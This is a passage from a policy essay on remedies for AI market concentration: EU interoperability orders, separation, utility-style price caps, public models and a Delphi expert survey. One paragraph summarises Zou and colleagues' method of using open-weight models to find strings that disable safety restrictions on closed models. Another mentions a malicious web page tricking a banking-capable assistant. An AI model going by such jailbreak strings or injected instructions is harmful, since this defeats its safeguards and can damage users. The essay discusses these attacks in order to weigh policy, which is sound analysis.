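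In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). The order is meant to let users wake their preferred assistant by voice, as they do with "Hey Google", and have it act inside other apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The search data will be anonymised. Google has until January 2027 to share the data and until July 2027 to change Android (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

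Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone would bypass hardware protections and could lead to a security catastrophe. The concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can operate a banking app could do serious damage if a malicious web page tricked it. But the same trick could work on Gemini, and the Digital Markets Act allows gatekeepers to take necessary and proportionate security measures. Google could therefore require every assistant, including its own, to pass the same security test. If Gemini passed and all its rivals failed, the Commission would have good reason to examine the test.

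American law offers much less. Vipra and Korinek cite Lina Khan's proposal to use the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must give competitors access to something they cannot do without. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* (2004) that it had never recognised this doctrine, and it seldom requires companies to help their rivals. A Senate bill to ban self-preferencing by large platforms cleared committee in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Without a new law, an American court would usually have to find a violation before restricting a company's conduct, as Judge Mehta did before he restricted Google's contracts for Gemini.

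Europe's experience with web browsers shows that such a rule can appear to work while its actual effect is hard to judge. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer European Windows users a choice of browsers. It later failed to show the choice screen on about 15 million computers for 14 months, and the European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Microsoft's browser lost its lead to Google's Chrome, but it had already been losing users before the screen appeared. Regulators should therefore check compliance themselves and expect that the rival they help may be another large company.

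### Separating cloud, model and application businesses

Separation makes a company divest its own products so that it no longer has an incentive to favour them. Vipra and Korinek treat it as a last resort if other measures fail to keep the market contestable. They suggest that regulators could bar investors in frontier developers from computing and search, or prevent developers from having exclusive control over their training data. The most restrictive version would bar companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using the results commercially.

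American courts can break up a company that has violated the Sherman Act, though they rarely do. The European Commission can impose structural remedies under the Digital Markets Act on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules, which normally means at least three findings against it in eight years. A general ban on combining cloud and model businesses would need new legislation in both the United States and the European Union.

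Vipra and Korinek cite the break-up of AT&T, which once ran most of America's telephone network, as a precedent. The government sued in 1974, but AT&T did not give up its local companies until 1984. Rivals then gained equal access to local customers, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than 60% within ten years. Long-distance prices also fell, partly because regulators cut the fees for using local networks. But the break-up did not stop the industry from combining again, and one of the separated local companies bought AT&T itself in 2005.

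An older railroad law fits today's cloud companies even more closely. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced or owned, so that they could not favour their own coal over their customers'. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares. A rule against cloud companies owning AI developers would need to define how large a stake counts as ownership.

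Separation can also raise prices, as in the earlier example, where two monopolists each added a margin and the price rose from $50 to $75. Supporters of separation can reply that the example assumes a monopoly at both levels. If several companies competed to build applications on the monopolist's computing, the second margin would disappear, and customers would pay about $50 and have more choice. Separation therefore makes more sense when at least one of the two layers would be competitive afterwards.

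The objection that developers need the cloud companies' money has weakened for Anthropic. In 2023 it might have struggled to replace Amazon and Google as investors, but its shares are now publicly traded. Forcing the two companies to sell their stakes would still leave Anthropic dependent on them for computing and sales, and would remove their financial reason to help it succeed. An authority that wanted to prevent foreclosure would do better to start with the contracts.

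### Utility-style rules on price, access and quality

If only one frontier developer survived, customers would need protection that competition could not provide. Vipra and Korinek suggest several rules from public utilities and banking:

- Similar customers would get similar terms, as American electricity law requires.
- Developers would have to keep their models reliable and report failures.
- Outside auditors would check safety, and developers would publish basic facts about their models' performance.
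- The most important developers would spend a set proportion on safety research, much as banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks.

Regulators could make some of these rules conditions of a licence to operate. Illinois, New York and California have since adopted parts of the list, such as audits, safety frameworks and incident reports, without calling AI a utility. But no American agency has general power to set AI prices, and the EU can act against unfairly high prices only if a company is already dominant.

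Price caps are the hardest part to design. A regulator that bases the cap on cost has to know the developer's costs, which the developer has reason to exaggerate. A generous cap encourages overspending, and a tight one may lead to underinvestment or a worse product. Vipra and Korinek also point out that costs change quickly. A cap based on GPT-6 Astra's cost per task would have been almost seven times the going rate eleven weeks later, when GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra.

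A cap on one fee may also achieve nothing. In the earlier insurance example, the seller kept all of its $10 million by raising its access fee. A cap on total revenue would work better there. If the regulator limited the seller's revenue to $6 million, the seller could charge $4 per unit with no access fee, or $2 per unit plus $20,000 for access. By Athey and Scott Morton's formulas, customers' money would go at least 50% further under either choice, counting the benefit of having more insurers.

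A developer that reaches its revenue cap has no financial reason to serve another customer or improve its model. Developers could also evade a cap on token prices by building models that use more tokens for the same answer, or by quietly substituting a weaker model. Regulators who cap prices therefore need to regulate quality as well.

Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984 and limited the company's average price rises to three percentage points below inflation. The regulator tightened the limit several times, and prices fell in real terms. But BT had stopped publishing figures on service quality, and by 1987 complaints about faults and broken payphones had become a political problem. BT resumed publishing the figures and later began compensating customers for slow repairs.

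Goldstein and Salib warn that a regulator who approves a single supplier might back the wrong approach to improving AI. This objection applies to only part of this programme, because a government can require equal terms and honest reporting without approving a monopoly or choosing a research method. Compliance costs are another concern, though a revenue threshold like New York's exempts most newcomers. Price caps are harder to justify while several developers compete, and would make most sense after a monopoly had lasted long enough for its costs to stabilise.

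### Public computing, public models and procurement

Governments can also create alternatives themselves. Public data centres give universities and small companies computing power they could not otherwise afford, and a publicly funded open-weight model remains available if a private developer raises its prices. Governments can fund both without new competition law.

BLOOM, an open-weight model trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, shows what public computing can achieve. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on it, and it gave outsiders a rare chance to study how a large model is made, but models that Meta shared soon overtook it. A one-off project can support research and teach people skills, but competing at the frontier requires repeatedly paying for new models.

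The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026) argues that open models are Europe's opportunity because the most powerful closed models require more computing power, data and users than Europe has. It adds that open models can be cheaper, faster and easier to adapt. Supporting them is a sensible goal for a public programme because it would protect the many customers who don't need the best model.

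Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, doubt that money alone will help. They argue that even successful European AI companies pass much of the value they create to American developers and cloud companies, and that European subsidies do not change the incentives behind this. Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, and the German translation company DeepL works with Amazon's cloud business. Spending on public data centres can also go to American companies. A government that bought 100,000 Nvidia accelerators at an illustrative $30,000 each could reduce its researchers' dependence on Amazon, but would still pay Nvidia $3 billion.

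Gahntz's structural conditions address this criticism. A government could require that software it pays for run on at least two clouds, or that a subsidised company publish its model's weights. It could also insist on a working backup. According to Kirkwood, a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and police. A second system that was ready to run might have helped those customers during the outage, when a legal right to switch would not have.

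Large buyers have created lasting competition before. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer in the early 1980s, it wanted a second supplier, so Intel licensed the design to AMD, which is now one of Nvidia's rivals. Government procurement has a more mixed record. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone. The next year it avoided depending on one company by dividing a similar programme among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, none of which was a newcomer.

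Buying from smaller suppliers can cost taxpayers more or give officials worse tools. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a service that must keep running than for a chatbot that drafts routine letters. International procurement agreements may stop governments from excluding foreign companies, though governments can usually apply a technical requirement to all bidders.

### Break-ups, open-weight models and safety

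Some of these remedies could make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek note that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. If a court split one frontier developer into two, both might rush their next models. Separating a developer from its cloud business carries less of this risk because it would not create another frontier developer.

An AI monopoly isn't reliably safer than a competitive market. A developer with high profits can build powerful models faster, and it may outbid everyone else for chips and researchers. Vipra and Korinek would therefore impose safety standards in both cases.

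The risk from open-weight models is more direct, because developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models, including one based on Meta's Llama, to find strings of text that disabled safety restrictions. The same strings worked to varying degrees against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

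Publishing weights has safety benefits too. Outside researchers can inspect a model properly, and users do not depend on one company's choices. Governments could keep most of these benefits by funding open models somewhat behind the frontier and testing each for dangerous capabilities before release. This would preserve competition for routine work, but not for the most capable models if those proved too dangerous to publish. For these models, Vipra and Korinek propose giving researchers more access than ordinary customers get, without publishing the weights.

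### The Delphi survey of European experts

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked specialists which European policies they preferred. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements. In spring 2024 they invited 203 people, and 29 answered. Nineteen took part in the second round: seven from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, six academics, five EU policymakers and one person from industry.

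In the second round, participants rated ways the EU's industrial policy could respond to the concentration of power in AI. Public infrastructure, such as computing power and shared data, scored a mean of 4.42 out of 5, and stricter antitrust rules and enforcement of the Digital Markets Act against gatekeepers scored 4.32. Support for start-ups and smaller companies scored 3.95, more money for open-source AI 3.53, and building up Europe's own large AI companies only 2.79. One participant did not see why a European competitor would necessarily serve citizens better, since it would face the same pressures as an American one.

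Another participant wanted a "CERN for AI", modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory, with €100 billion in funding over ten years. That is roughly $12 billion a year, far less than the largest companies spend. Alphabet invested more than four times that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

The panel is too small to establish an order between the top two answers, because the gap would disappear if one person changed one score by two points. Companies that would have to follow stricter rules were also barely represented. Antitrust looked less important when the first round asked participants to rank five priorities for AI governance. It was combined with open-source policies and came fourth, although the scores were close. In the same round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up. The survey is evidence that these specialists preferred public infrastructure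 and stricter enforcement to European giants, but it cannot show that either would work.

### Where competition law runs out

Competition authorities cannot create a second ASML. Governments can subsidize new suppliers, but these take years to start producing. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production there only in late 2024, with American subsidies and ASML's machines. Governments can also protect new mineral producers from price wars. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, an American producer of rare earths, a minimum price for ten years. A similar guarantee might revive gallium production outside China, at the taxpayer's expense.

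Dividing a natural monopoly, however, raises costs. In the earlier cost example, a well-regulated monopolist could charge $2 a unit, while two competitors would need to charge $3. But few regulators do their work that well, and a newcomer might later find a cheaper way to train models. So even if a single developer had lower costs, its regulator should leave the market open to others.

Competition law is least suited to limiting political power. A market split equally among six developers would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,667, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Those developers could still campaign together against the same tax, and merger authorities have no test for that kind of influence. Congress could require fuller disclosure of political spending, but under *Citizens United* (2010) it cannot limit what companies spend independently on elections.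 An antitrust exemption for safety could make the problem worse if it let the largest developers negotiate in private. Voters who fear rule by a few need laws on political money and government use of AI, as well as a competitive market.

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter review of mergers and partnerships | Foreclosure and the loss of future rivals | May leave start-ups without a buyer or investor |
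| Interoperability and easier switching | Lock-in to a cloud or assistant | Applications remain costly to move, and long contracts still bind |
| Equal access and bans on self-preferencing | Unfair control of distribution | Hard to monitor, and may help another giant |
| Separation of cloud, model and application businesses | Conflicts of interest between layers | Slow, and can raise prices |
| Utility-style rules | High prices, unequal access and poor quality | Costs change quickly, and sellers can shift charges between fees |
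| Public computing, models and procurement conditions | Dependence on a few private suppliers | Expensive at the frontier, and much of the money may go to dominant suppliers |
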